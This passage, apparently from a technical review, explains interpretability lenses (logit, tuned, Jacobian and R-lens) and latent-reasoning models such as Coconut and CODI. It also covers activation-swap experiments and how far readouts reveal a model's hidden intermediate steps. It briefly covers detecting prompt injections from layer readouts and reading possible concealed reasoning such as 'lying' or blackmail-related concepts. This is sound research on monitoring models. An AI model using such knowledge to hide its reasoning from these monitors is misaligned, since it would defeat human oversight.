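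"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested models with up to 20 billion parameters. In the Pythia family and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer. It was also much less biased towards particular words. The paper measured this bias by averaging the readout over a large sample of text and comparing it with the average final output. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, these averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

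The tuned lens's better forecasts could still come from information that the model ignores. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's readout, then removed the same directions from the model's activations. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that mattered most to the lens were largely those that mattered most to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and they found none that mattered only to the lens. Tiwari and colleagues found a much weaker overlap for their truth probe. But the tuned lens has an advantage in this test, because its training selects whatever predicts the model's output. The correlation shows that the lens forecasts the output from information the model uses, but not whether it also reveals the model's intermediate steps.

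For some questions, a forecast is what a researcher needs. Belrose and colleagues gave small models prompts in which the worked examples had wrong answers. The readout was most accurate at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one, so partway through the network the models had a better answer than the one they gave. The lens could find that answer because it was still a possible output, even though the models discarded it.

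They also used the readouts to detect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack the model. Their detector learned how the probabilities of the possible answers normally change across the layers of Pythia 12B, then flagged unusual patterns. It was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a simpler detector, which only measured how unusual a middle-layer activation was, did about as well or better on all but one task, so translating the activations into words added little.

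### Why a good forecast can hide the steps

For the spider prompt, the tuned lens's training objective can work against the researcher. If A_l and b_l could be replaced by any function of the activation, the readout with the lowest average KL divergence would be

q(v) = E[ p_final(v) | h_l ]

This is the average of the model's final outputs over all the texts that produce the activation h_l. The word "spider" gets a high probability in that average only if the model is likely to write "spider" next. If the model is about to write "8", the best readout is "8", even if the activation clearly encodes a spider.

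Suppose that in the toy model the rotated spider activation, (−1, 3), leads to a final activation of (−2, −2), for which the model outputs "8" with a probability above 99%. A correction that only undoes the rotation gives "spider" 88%, and the KL divergence between this prediction and the model's output is about 7.1, using natural logarithms. A correction that sends (−1, 3) straight to (−2, −2) has a divergence of zero. Training favours the second correction, so the finished lens would show "8" at a layer where the model has only computed "spider".

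Real tuned lenses can't always do this, because one affine map has to serve every text and can't look up thousands of unrelated facts. The single matrix that Zhang and colleagues fitted also did worse on two-hop questions. A tuned lens should therefore skip a step mainly where a simple map can predict the result. Elsewhere, some trace of the bridge entity may remain. Still, Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

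Belrose and colleagues count the same objective as a strength. A probe trained on correct answers might infer "spider" on its own, but the tuned lens is trained only on the model's outputs, so training doesn't reward it for adding information the model lacks. The drawback is that the lens is best at reporting the model's eventual output, which an observer could learn by waiting.

The logit lens has no training that could bias it towards the answer, but it also reads activations only through the directions the model uses for output. It shows "spider" if the model's representation of a spider happens to resemble the one it uses when preparing to write the word.

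### What a top-ranked token means

Softmax probabilities always add up to 100%, so every activation has a top-ranked token, even if it encodes nothing a word could express. A high rank means that the activation points more towards that token's output direction than towards the others. A bridge entity can be clearly present at rank 40, behind likely next words, because both lenses treat every position as if the model were about to output a token there. At "webs" in the spider prompt, the likely next words include "is", which is the next word in the prompt.

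When "spider" ranks first, it may be an intermediate conclusion, a word the model is likely to write soon, an echo of the input, or a loose association with "webs" that the model doesn't use to count legs. Changing the prompt helps to narrow this down. If "spider" changes to "bee" when the prompt describes an animal that makes honey instead of webs, the readout at least follows the animal's identity. Even then, the lens shows only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it.

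Both lenses are also limited by the vocabulary, because they rank single tokens and many concepts take several. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", a plant's response to the length of the day. A tokenizer may split the word so that only "photo" appears in the readout, which could equally stand for a photograph. Names have the same problem, since a high score for "Stevie" could refer to anyone with that name.

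Other concepts have no short name. In Oskin's model, most of the units he examined in the feed-forward layers (the MLPs) responded selectively to some property of the text, but only about half of them wrote anything to the residual stream that decoded to a recognisable category of words. The units without a readable category tended to represent abstract concepts, which the model spread over many units and which became readable as words only in the last layers, if at all. This was a single, specially built model, but the result suggests that a lens could show only fragments, such as "upset", of a belief like "the user would be upset to hear this".

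### Models that pass on vectors instead of words

Lenses have an obvious use in models that reason step by step without writing the steps down. Normally a model turns its final activation into a token and then reads that token back in. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this detour. Their method, Coconut, takes the activation after the last layer at one position and uses it directly as the input at the next:

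Normal step: input at position t+1 = embedding of the chosen token

Vector step: input at position t+1 = h_t, the last-layer activation at position t

Here the embedding is the vector that the model looks up for a token. One special marker starts the vector steps and another ends them, and then the model writes its answer as usual. Each vector step is a full forward pass, so a result that forms in the late layers can return to the early layers without the model writing it, as with back-patching.

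Coconut learns this in stages, starting with training on written solutions. The next stage replaces the first written step with one or two vectors, a later stage replaces the first two steps, and so on until no text is left before the answer. The model is scored only on the text that remains, so a vector has to help the model predict that text but need not resemble the step it replaced.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) drops the stages and trains one model on two tasks at once. The model writes out a solution and the answer when acting as teacher, and produces six vectors and then the answer when acting as student. A third part of the training objective pulls the student's activations in every layer towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". The idea is that the teacher's activation there already reflects the reasoning it has written. CODI also passes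 each vector through a small extra network before reusing it.

Both teams tested GPT-2 on GSM8k, school-level arithmetic word problems. Shen and colleagues report that GPT-2 solved 19.1% when it answered at once, 34.1% with Coconut, 43.7% with CODI and 44.1% with written reasoning. CODI was about 2.7 times as fast as writing out even very terse solutions. Without the training term that matches its activations at the colon to those from written reasoning, CODI solved only 24.5%. If larger models could gain similar speed with as little loss of accuracy, developers would have a strong reason to give up readable reasoning.

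### Whether the vectors do any work

We should check whether the model needs the vectors before decoding them. Hao and colleagues studied them using a logic task called ProsQA. Each question lists made-up facts, such as that every grimpus is a rorpus, and asks which of two categories somebody called Alex belongs to. The researchers made the model switch to text after one or two vectors and looked at which category it would name next. After one vector, the most likely category was "lempus", at 33%. After two, it was "rorpus", at 87%, which can be reached through "grimpus" but not through "lempus". They took this to mean that the vectors kept several paths open at once, as in a breadth-first search.

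The Coconut paper's own comparisons leave some doubt about how much the vectors contribute. On ProsQA, Coconut scored 97.0%, while a model given the same staged training without the vectors scored 95.5%. The vectors mattered much more on arithmetic, where Coconut scored 34.1% and the model without them scored 21.6%.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested this in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* by ending the vector steps early. On ProsQA and a second logic dataset, Coconut and CODI nearly always gave the same answer with no vectors, while models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps. They also trained models that could answer immediately, after text, or after vectors, so that all three modes had the same training. On logic, Coconut then did equally well with and without vectors, and CODI's two scores were within 0.4 percentage points of each other. The advantage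 on these tasks seems to come from training on worked solutions. The model might still do some search while it reads the question, but it doesn't need the vectors for that.

On arithmetic, ending the vectors early did change the answers, so this is where reading the vectors could help explain what the models output. The models still didn't need all of the vectors. In an earlier version of the paper, Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that the GPT-2 models settled on their final answers after roughly 54% to 69% of them.

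### Intermediate values, in order and out of sight

The logit lens suits these vectors better than it suits middle layers, because the vectors come from the last layer, whose format the unembedding is trained to decode. In one problem that Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested, Carmen needs 10 minutes for each crossword and 5 for each sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. Her total time is (10 × 3) + (5 × 8) = 30 + 40 = 70 minutes. In a Coconut model, the top-ranked token was "30" at the second readout, "40" at the fifth and "70" at the seventh, with formatting marks ranked first at the readouts in between.

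Shen and colleagues saw a similar alternation in CODI, with seemingly meaningless vectors between the results. They suggest that the model may need more than one pass to compute each value. When CODI answered correctly, the expected intermediate results appeared in the top five tokens 97.1% of the time with one step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three.

The words in the readout probably don't capture everything the vectors contribute. When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out only the intermediate results, as the lens would show them, it solved 34.0% of the problems, about ten percentage points fewer than CODI. Adding operators such as × and + raised this only to 35.7%. CODI's training differs in other ways too, so the gap is a rough measure of what the readout misses.

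Longer chains are a harder test of whether the steps appear in order. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer model with CODI on a task whose intermediate values are all known. Given a list of numbers, the task is to start with the first and, for each later number, multiply by it, add 1 and take the remainder after dividing by 50. For 4, 9 and 6, the intermediate value is 4 × 9 + 1 = 37. The next step gives 37 × 6 + 1 = 223, so the answer is the remainder, 23.

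On two-step problems, the logit lens found the intermediate value at all six vectors, with average probabilities between 36% and 71%. To test how the value affected the answer at each position, Liang and Pan changed the second number in the prompt and then restored activations from the original run. Restoring them at the starting marker and the first two vectors repaired many answers, but restoring them at later vectors repaired none, even though the value was just as readable there. The last number in the list never became readable in the vectors. Attention carried it directly from the prompt to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate value.

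In three-step chains, both intermediate values appeared. In chains of four or more steps, only the last one or two appeared, even when the chain had 31 steps. Giving the model up to 20 vectors didn't make the others appear.

Liang and Pan explain that the model can often get the right answer from the last few numbers and a rough summary of what came before, because many of the multiplications erase information. Only the remainder after division by 50 counts, so multiplying by 10 takes both 3 and 8 to 30 and leaves just five possible results. About 59% of the multipliers in the task share a factor with 50 and so merge different values in this way. This is a better explanation than that the model computed the early steps invisibly.

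When the divisor was a prime such as 41, no multiplication erased information, so the answer depended on every earlier step. Accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate value disappeared from the readout. A second task, which had no modular arithmetic and let the researchers set how much information each step destroyed, gave the same pattern. So in these small models, missing steps in the readout meant either that the task allowed a shortcut or that the model was failing.

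### Recovering a whole solution

A few correct numbers among the top tokens could be a coincidence, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for complete solutions. They took the ten highest-ranked tokens at each vector and worked backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers each step needed had appeared before its result.

For Coconut on GPT-2, they found the reference solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and also letting the model take numbers straight from the question raised it to 93%. With both allowances, the figure was 65% to 71% for Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, and for CODI on both GPT-2 and Llama. When numbers could not come straight from the question, it was only 8% to 17% in these three cases. Their vectors mostly showed the results of steps but not the numbers used in them, so anyone reading the vectors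 has to supply part of the calculation.

The search rarely produced false positives. Given five solutions from unrelated problems of the same length, it found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time. When the model's answer was wrong, the search found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases, but the model usually encoded an incorrect one more strongly.

This search needs a known solution, which somebody monitoring a model wouldn't have, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried a second method that starts from the readout. They took the top-ranked whole number at each vector as the result of a step and looked for a calculation that would produce it. To check the guess, they changed one number in the question and saw whether the readout changed to match. For example, if the guess is 10 × 3 = 30 and they change the time Carmen needs for a crossword from 10 minutes to 11, "30" should become "33".

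On 460 suitable problems, this produced a complete solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when at least one of three such checks per step had to succeed, and for 67% when all three had to. The share was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so a missing solution could be a sign that the answer is unreliable. The checks show that a readout follows the numbers in the question. This is stronger evidence than a single match, but it doesn't show that the model went on to use the value.

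This test used only problems whose numbers each fit in a single token, as the lens requires. Model size may matter too. Moving from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 1B cut Coconut's share of verified solutions by up to 49 points but changed CODI's by no more than 8. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* extends both methods to a model with 4 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

Coconut and CODI also learn from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect the logit lens to work less well on models that learn to reason in vectors during their original training, with less pressure to stay close to language. GPT-6 Astra uses a different design, recurrent depth, which repeats layers before each token, so success with Coconut and CODI is weak evidence that a lens could read Astra's intermediate steps.

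## The Jacobian lens

To show an intermediate conclusion, a lens has to convert an activation into the unembedding's format without also carrying out the rest of the model's computation. The logit lens doesn't convert the activation, and the tuned lens's conversion can produce the final answer instead of the intermediate conclusion. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a third kind, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measure how small changes to an activation affect what the model goes on to write, and build the conversion from those measurements rather than training it to predict anything. The readouts of "spider", "fight" and "fake" in Claude came from this lens.

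### From a small change to a ranked list

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. For a function that turns several numbers into several others, each entry gives the rate at which one output changes when one input changes slightly. In the toy model used earlier to test the logit lens, one layer held a spider as (−1, 3), while the output format was (3, 1). If the remaining layers only undo this rotation, they turn (x, y) into (y, −x). Increasing x by 0.01 then lowers the second output by 0.01 and leaves the first alone, while increasing y by 0.01 raises the first output by 0.01. With one row per output, the Jacobian is

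J = [ (0, 1), (−1, 0) ]

Multiplying this matrix by (−1, 3) gives (3, 1), and the unembedding ranks "spider" first again.

The layers of a real model do much more than rotate, and their slopes differ from text to text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore take an average for each layer l:

J_l = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t ]

Here h_l,t is the activation after layer l at position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer activation at the same position or a later one. E is the average over all such pairs of positions in a collection of ordinary texts. The readout is then

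readout at layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l were the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this would be the logit lens.

Averaging over texts separates a concept from its use in one sentence. In the spider prompt, representing the spider slightly more strongly should make "8" more likely, because the model is about to look up the number of legs. In a story about a cellar, the same change might favour "web" or "bite". The shared effect across such contexts is that the model becomes more likely to say "spider" at some point, and the average keeps mostly this effect. A word's high rank in the readout therefore means that, across many contexts, such an activation would make the model more likely to say that word, even if it won't do so here.

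The average includes later positions because models often retrieve information before using it. After reading "Michael Jordan", a model may already represent basketball, although "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. That representation affects the output several tokens later.

It's less clear how much the later positions contribute. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, credits them with most of the J-lens's measured advantage, since versions that used only the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests. Gurnee and colleagues describe their results as fairly consistent across versions. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept ranked in the top ten, using Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The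 full lens averaged 18.7 per prompt and a lens built only from same-position slopes averaged 17.1, so in that model, at least, most of the benefit remained without the later positions.

Computing J_l takes four steps:

1. Run a text of 128 tokens through the model and save the activations at every layer.
2. Choose one of the numbers in the final activation and work backwards through the network to find how strongly each earlier activation affects it. This is backpropagation, the procedure that also computes the slopes for training, and one backward pass supplies a row of the matrix for every layer.
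3. Repeat this for every other number in the final activation.
4. Average the results over positions, then over texts.

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts to build the J-lens. For a model whose activations have 5,000 numbers, that would take five million backward passes, though they can run in batches. But ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda and two colleagues used four texts to build one for an open model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. Once the matrices exist, a readout takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last one sometimes added noise.

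### Watching a calculation

The clearest example of several steps in one forward pass comes from Claude Opus 4.5, given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The steps give 21, 42 and 49, and the model writes only 49. The readouts below come from the prompt's final token, with depth as a percentage of the model's layers.

| Depth | What the readout contains |
|---|---|
| First third | None of the three numbers |
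| From there to about 70% | All three rise through the ranking together |
| About 71% | 21 reaches first place |
| About 79% | 42 reaches first place |
| Final layers | 49 reaches first place |

The joint rise may mean only that the model is preparing to produce some number. The order in which the values reach the top is the evidence for separate steps. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so the gap between 21 and 42 is two samples wide, and the order is more certain than the exact depths. When they replaced activations with ones from other runs, the values affected the answer at the same depths where the lens showed them.

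Another experiment makes it less likely that 21 and 42 are merely poor early guesses at the answer. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." Partway through "crookedly", the readout showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers, then "seven". Only the last few layers switched to the rest of "crookedly". No number was a sensible next token there, and without the instruction, concepts like these almost never appeared.

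### Three lenses on the same questions

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the text nor the model's predicted output. The sets covered two-hop questions, arithmetic, rhymes, misspelled words, questions in other languages, and passages that hint at an idea without naming it. For example, a passage might hint at fame by describing a woman who can't buy groceries without strangers whispering and holding up their phones.

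For each prompt, the researchers chose one token position and took the concept's best rank there across all layers. They called a concept recovered at k if that rank was k or better, so a concept whose best rank was third counted as recovered for k = 3 and above. They plotted the share of recovered concepts against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

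The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-hop questions and hinted ideas, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last, recovering almost nothing on hinted ideas and rhymes. In those two sets, the readout position was a full stop or a line break, where the likely next token reveals little about what the model has inferred.

The other two lenses do worse on a question about the colour of Mars that doesn't name the planet. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" through successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but before about 58% of the depth it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards. "Mars" was still in its list in some layers, but the predicted answer had pushed it down. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens was even less useful, because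 its matrix left activations almost unchanged and nearly all of its advantage in predicting the output came from the constant vector it adds, which is the same for every text.

*J-Space* (2026) runs a version of the spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" overtake it. This is only one prompt, but a two-step answer would require this order.

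The main score doesn't fully capture this difference because it uses only the best layer. A lens that finds "spider" only near the end gets as much credit as one that finds it several layers earlier. The score also covers only concepts the researchers knew to look for, so it doesn't measure how often a lens ranks a concept highly when the model isn't using it.

The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, since they want to read the model's intermediate steps, not its output. It also helps explain why *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reached the opposite conclusion. The paper reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the next size up, but it tested whether each lens recovered the model's next token. The J-lens also did worse on the five tokens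 that followed, which is harder to explain because its average includes later positions. The logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2, and the experiment didn't look for hidden intermediate concepts. The result is still a reason not to assume that the J-lens improves on the logit lens in very small models.

### Why a slope doesn't jump to the answer

The tuned lens and the J-lens both multiply an activation by a matrix, but only the tuned lens skips steps. Nanda explains the difference by contrasting the Jacobian with linear regression, which fits the best straight-line prediction of the final activation from an earlier one. If the model now represents basketball, that prediction includes whatever later layers usually work out from basketball. The Jacobian measures what the model would be more likely to say if it represented basketball very slightly more strongly. Such a small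 change rarely sets off any new processing, so the result mainly reflects the concept itself.

Suppose a number s measures how strongly an activation represents a spider. It is 3 in texts about spiders and 0 in all others. Later layers copy s into the score for "spider". They also look up the number of legs and add 4 to the score for "8" whenever s is above 1.5.

| Method | Slope for "spider" | Slope for "8" | Scores when s = 3 | Top word |
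|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 | 4/3 | "spider" 3, "8" 4 | "8" |
| Average Jacobian | 1 | 0 | "spider" 3, "8" 0 | "spider" |

Regression fits a line that rises from 0 to 4 as s goes from 0 to 3, so its slope includes the lookup's effect. The Jacobian measures only the effect of tiny changes in s around 0 and 3. Those changes don't cross 1.5, so the Jacobian leaves out the lookup's effect.

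This contrast depends on how the activations are distributed. Yan and colleagues use a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein to show that, if the activations h follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average Jacobian equals the regression slope exactly:

E[J] = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Here y is the average of the final-layer activations at the current and later positions, and Cov is covariance. If s in the example followed a bell curve, some texts would fall very near s = 1.5, where a tiny change switches the lookup on. The slope there is very steep, and including it would raise the average slope to the regression slope. Nanda's explanation therefore works only if real activations are rarely near such switching points.

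Yan and colleagues treat any gap between the two slopes as an error in the J-lens. The gap may be an advantage for reading intermediate steps, because the regression slope, not the J-lens, skips over them.

They also found that most of the total effect comes from a small share of position pairs, which suggests an easy way to improve the lens. In some of these pairs the two positions are the same or close together, and in others one position influences many later ones or is influenced by many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average count of top-ten appearances from 18.7 to 22.1, though it didn't help on two-hop questions. Keeping only the strongest 1% lowered the count to 16.5. They describe the work as unfinished, and these results come from one fairly small model.

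### How much of an activation the lens accounts for

The J-lens gives every vocabulary token its own direction in the residual stream, namely a row of the matrix W_U J_l. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions can usually be combined to produce any activation, in endlessly many ways. That makes an unrestricted combination uninformative, and Gurnee and colleagues ask instead how closely a few directions can approximate an activation. They define the J-space as the set of all vectors of the form

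a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0

where the v's are any k of the lens directions and k is usually at most 25. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a subspace in the sense of linear algebra. The sum of two of its members may need 50 directions, which would put it outside the set.

The researchers arrived at the limit of 25 by adding directions one at a time until the next one improved the approximation less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at around 25 directions. Together, those directions explained at most about 10% of the variance in the activations, beyond what the same number of random directions explained. Most of the variation between activations lies outside the J-space, and much of it seems to concern syntax and bookkeeping. *J-Space* points out that the 10% figure doesn't mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the dimensions or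 holds a tenth of the information.

Twenty-five directions don't amount to 25 separate ideas. After Claude had read only the word "shark", the readout already included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". To measure capacity in ideas, the researchers gave Claude lists of 80 words and checked at every comma which of them ranked in the top 25 in at least one middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole list was present after Claude had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. When a list of animals changed to a list of colours, most of the animals were gone after one colour.

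The lens seems to show a category by listing many of its members, so "whale" in a readout doesn't establish that the text mentioned a whale or that the model was representing one in particular. The results also suggest that a conclusion may disappear from the readout soon after the text changes subject, even though attention can still retrieve it from earlier positions.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space as a workspace, a small shared store that many parts of the network can write to and read from. They think the model uses it for reporting and flexible reasoning, while much routine processing happens outside it.

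### Other models and the early layers

Anthropic shared a draft of the paper with Nanda, who replicated its main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They used only 25 texts and left out the first four tokens of each, where activations are unusually large.

Many Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary hold a whole phrase, so its lens can name ideas that would take several tokens in English. After "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, the readout contained Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" and "this sentence", followed shortly by "song" or "poem". These tokens also appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and other ambiguous text, and less often once extra text made the meaning clear. Subtracting their directions made the model worse at working out the context. The researchers take this as early evidence that the lens can sometimes show what kind of processing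 a model is doing, as well as the results. But they haven't ruled out that subtracting the directions may simply have damaged the model.

The J-lens's readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a network. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there. Yan and colleagues found that a straight-line approximation had larger errors for layers further from the output, which suggests that the lens fails to read the early layers.

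*R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The R-lens changes how slopes pass backwards through each layer without changing the model's own computation. It halves the slope where the network multiplies two numbers that both depend on the activation. Without this correction, the slope of x · x is 2x, and multiplying that by x gives 2x², twice the true value. The R-lens also treats the scaling factors in the normalisation steps as constants, so that errors build up less from layer to layer.

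In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", "Japan" appeared at the word "sushi" in layer 2 with the R-lens, but only in layer 14 with the J-lens. At "Verona", around layer 5, "Italy" ranked first with the R-lens and below 1,000th with the J-lens. At least some of the noise in J-lens readouts from early layers therefore comes from the method. "Japan" in layer 2 could be an association with sushi rather than a step towards Tokyo. However, removing R-lens directions generally reduced accuracy more than removing J-lens directions. The R-lens's advantage over the J-lens grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested.

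### Concepts that need more than one word

Like the older lenses, the J-lens ranks single tokens, so it shows only "phot" for photosynthesis and "black" for blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For the template lens, Claude wrote short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, and the researchers averaged the model's activations just before each word to get a direction for it. This lens worked about equally well for short and long words, but sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The oracle lens uses two more models, trained to produce free-form phrases. For "black", it produced phrases such as "personal leverage over him", but it takes much more compute.

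*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces the Concept Lens, a method that needs less compute. It takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens and has the model complete them into candidate concepts, with the original prompt as context. For example, if "black" ranks highly for a question about an object whose gravity traps light, "black hole" is a likely candidate. To score a candidate, the method prompts the model to remember the concept and then read an unrelated sentence about Paris. The concept leaves a trace in the activations over that sentence, and the method compares this trace with the original activation.

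Gong and colleagues tested their method on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank questions and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The right concept ranked in the top ten for 36.6% of questions when the first tokens came from a J-lens, and for 54.5% when they came from an R-lens. The figure for the template lens was 21.7%, largely because its word list contained only about a quarter of the concepts. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates by hand, their method ranked it in the top ten for 80% to 99% of questions, depending on the model and the lens. The main difficulty is therefore getting the right concept into the list of candidates.

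The model reads the prompt before proposing candidates, so a plausible phrase could come from the text rather than the activation. Gong and colleagues tested this by keeping the candidates fixed and swapping in an activation from a different prompt, and the ranking changed to match the new activation. In one example, a small Llama model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one of them contradictory. For the contradictory version, the top-ranked concept was "contradiction between the statements", which the answer didn't mention.

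A ranked list also doesn't record how its entries relate, and using whole phrases only partly solves this. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" are easy to connect because we know the question. A list with "user", "assistant" and "lying" wouldn't show who the model thinks is lying, or whether it has only considered the possibility. Some readouts make no sense, even in the middle layers, where the lens works best. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise, and they haven't measured how common they are.

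## Testing whether the model uses what a readout shows

A lens can rank "spider" first in a layer even if no later computation depends on that concept. To find out whether the model uses a concept, researchers change the activation partway through a forward pass, let the remaining layers run and see whether the output changes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading and steering together make a stricter test than either alone.

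### Four ways to change an activation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used it to study how models count letters. One prompt, called clean, might be "The number of a's in apple is", with the answer 1. A corrupted version asks about "ada", where the answer is 2. They ran both prompts, then ran the corrupted one again with a single activation from the clean run in place of its own. Their score measures how far this brings back the clean answer:

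restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Δ is the model's score for the clean answer minus the average score of its two strongest rivals. If Δ is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the patch, the patch recovers half of the drop, so restoration is 0.5. Negative restoration means the copied activation lowers the clean answer's score relative to those rivals.

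Patching transfers everything in the copied activation, so it can locate the relevant information but can't tell which concept carries it. Ablation and steering are more selective because they change the activation h only along one direction v, here scaled to length 1:

ablation: h ← h − (h · v) v

steering: h ← h + α v

Ablation removes whatever h contains along v, and steering adds an amount α of it. Neither puts a specific alternative in the place of the original concept. A swap does, by exchanging the amounts of two concepts in the same activation:

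c = V⁺h, then h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the directions for "spider" and "ant". Multiplying h by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts c of the two directions that best reproduce h, and σ swaps those amounts.

Suppose each activation has three numbers, the spider direction is (1, 0, 0) and the ant direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (3.6, 0.8, 5) then consists of 3 units of spider, 1 unit of ant and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). Swapping the two amounts gives 1 unit of spider and 3 of ant, so the activation becomes (2.8, 2.4, 5). The remainder, which might encode that the question is about legs, stays the same. The pseudoinverse is needed because the two directions overlap. A plain dot product with the ant direction would give 2.8 instead of 1, because it would count much of the spider component as ant.

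### Replacing the spider with an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses directions from the J-lens. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction at every token position changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the spider prompt from "8" to "6". Such swaps also work across languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude gave the Chinese word for "big", and the English word "big" was readable in the middle layers. Swapping the English "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Similar swaps changed a planned rhyme and a choice between two strategies.

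Gurnee and colleagues systematically tested swaps on 50 two-hop prompts with known bridge entities. They chose each replacement at random from the same category as the true one. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's first choice. This standard is much stricter than the one in the 2024 tests by Yang and colleagues, which counted any improvement in the right direction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the directions of the logit lens or the tuned lens succeeded substantially less often.

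In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) ran a two-hop swap test on Qwen3.6-27B, and 47 of 90 swaps (52%) succeeded. Without intervention, the model answered only 57 of the 90 questions correctly, so some of the failures may be unrelated to the swap.

If many parts of the network read the same representation, one swap should work for different questions about the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues replaced Claude's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude gave the matching fact about China each time. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 swaps (40%) succeeded. Wang and Reid got 42% on Qwen.

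The average combines very different results, since 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept was weakly present along its lens direction. Claude may handle small numbers outside the part of the activation that the lens captures, or represent them along directions that don't match the number words. Either way, Claude needed the number in the question to answer it, so the failed swaps don't show that it ignored the number.

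### Whether the spider direction contains the answer

The swap from "spider" to "ant" could work without the model looking up anything about ants. Pages about spiders often mention eight legs, so the direction for "spider" may overlap with the one for "8", and the direction for "ant" with the one for "6". The swap would then insert some of the answer directly.

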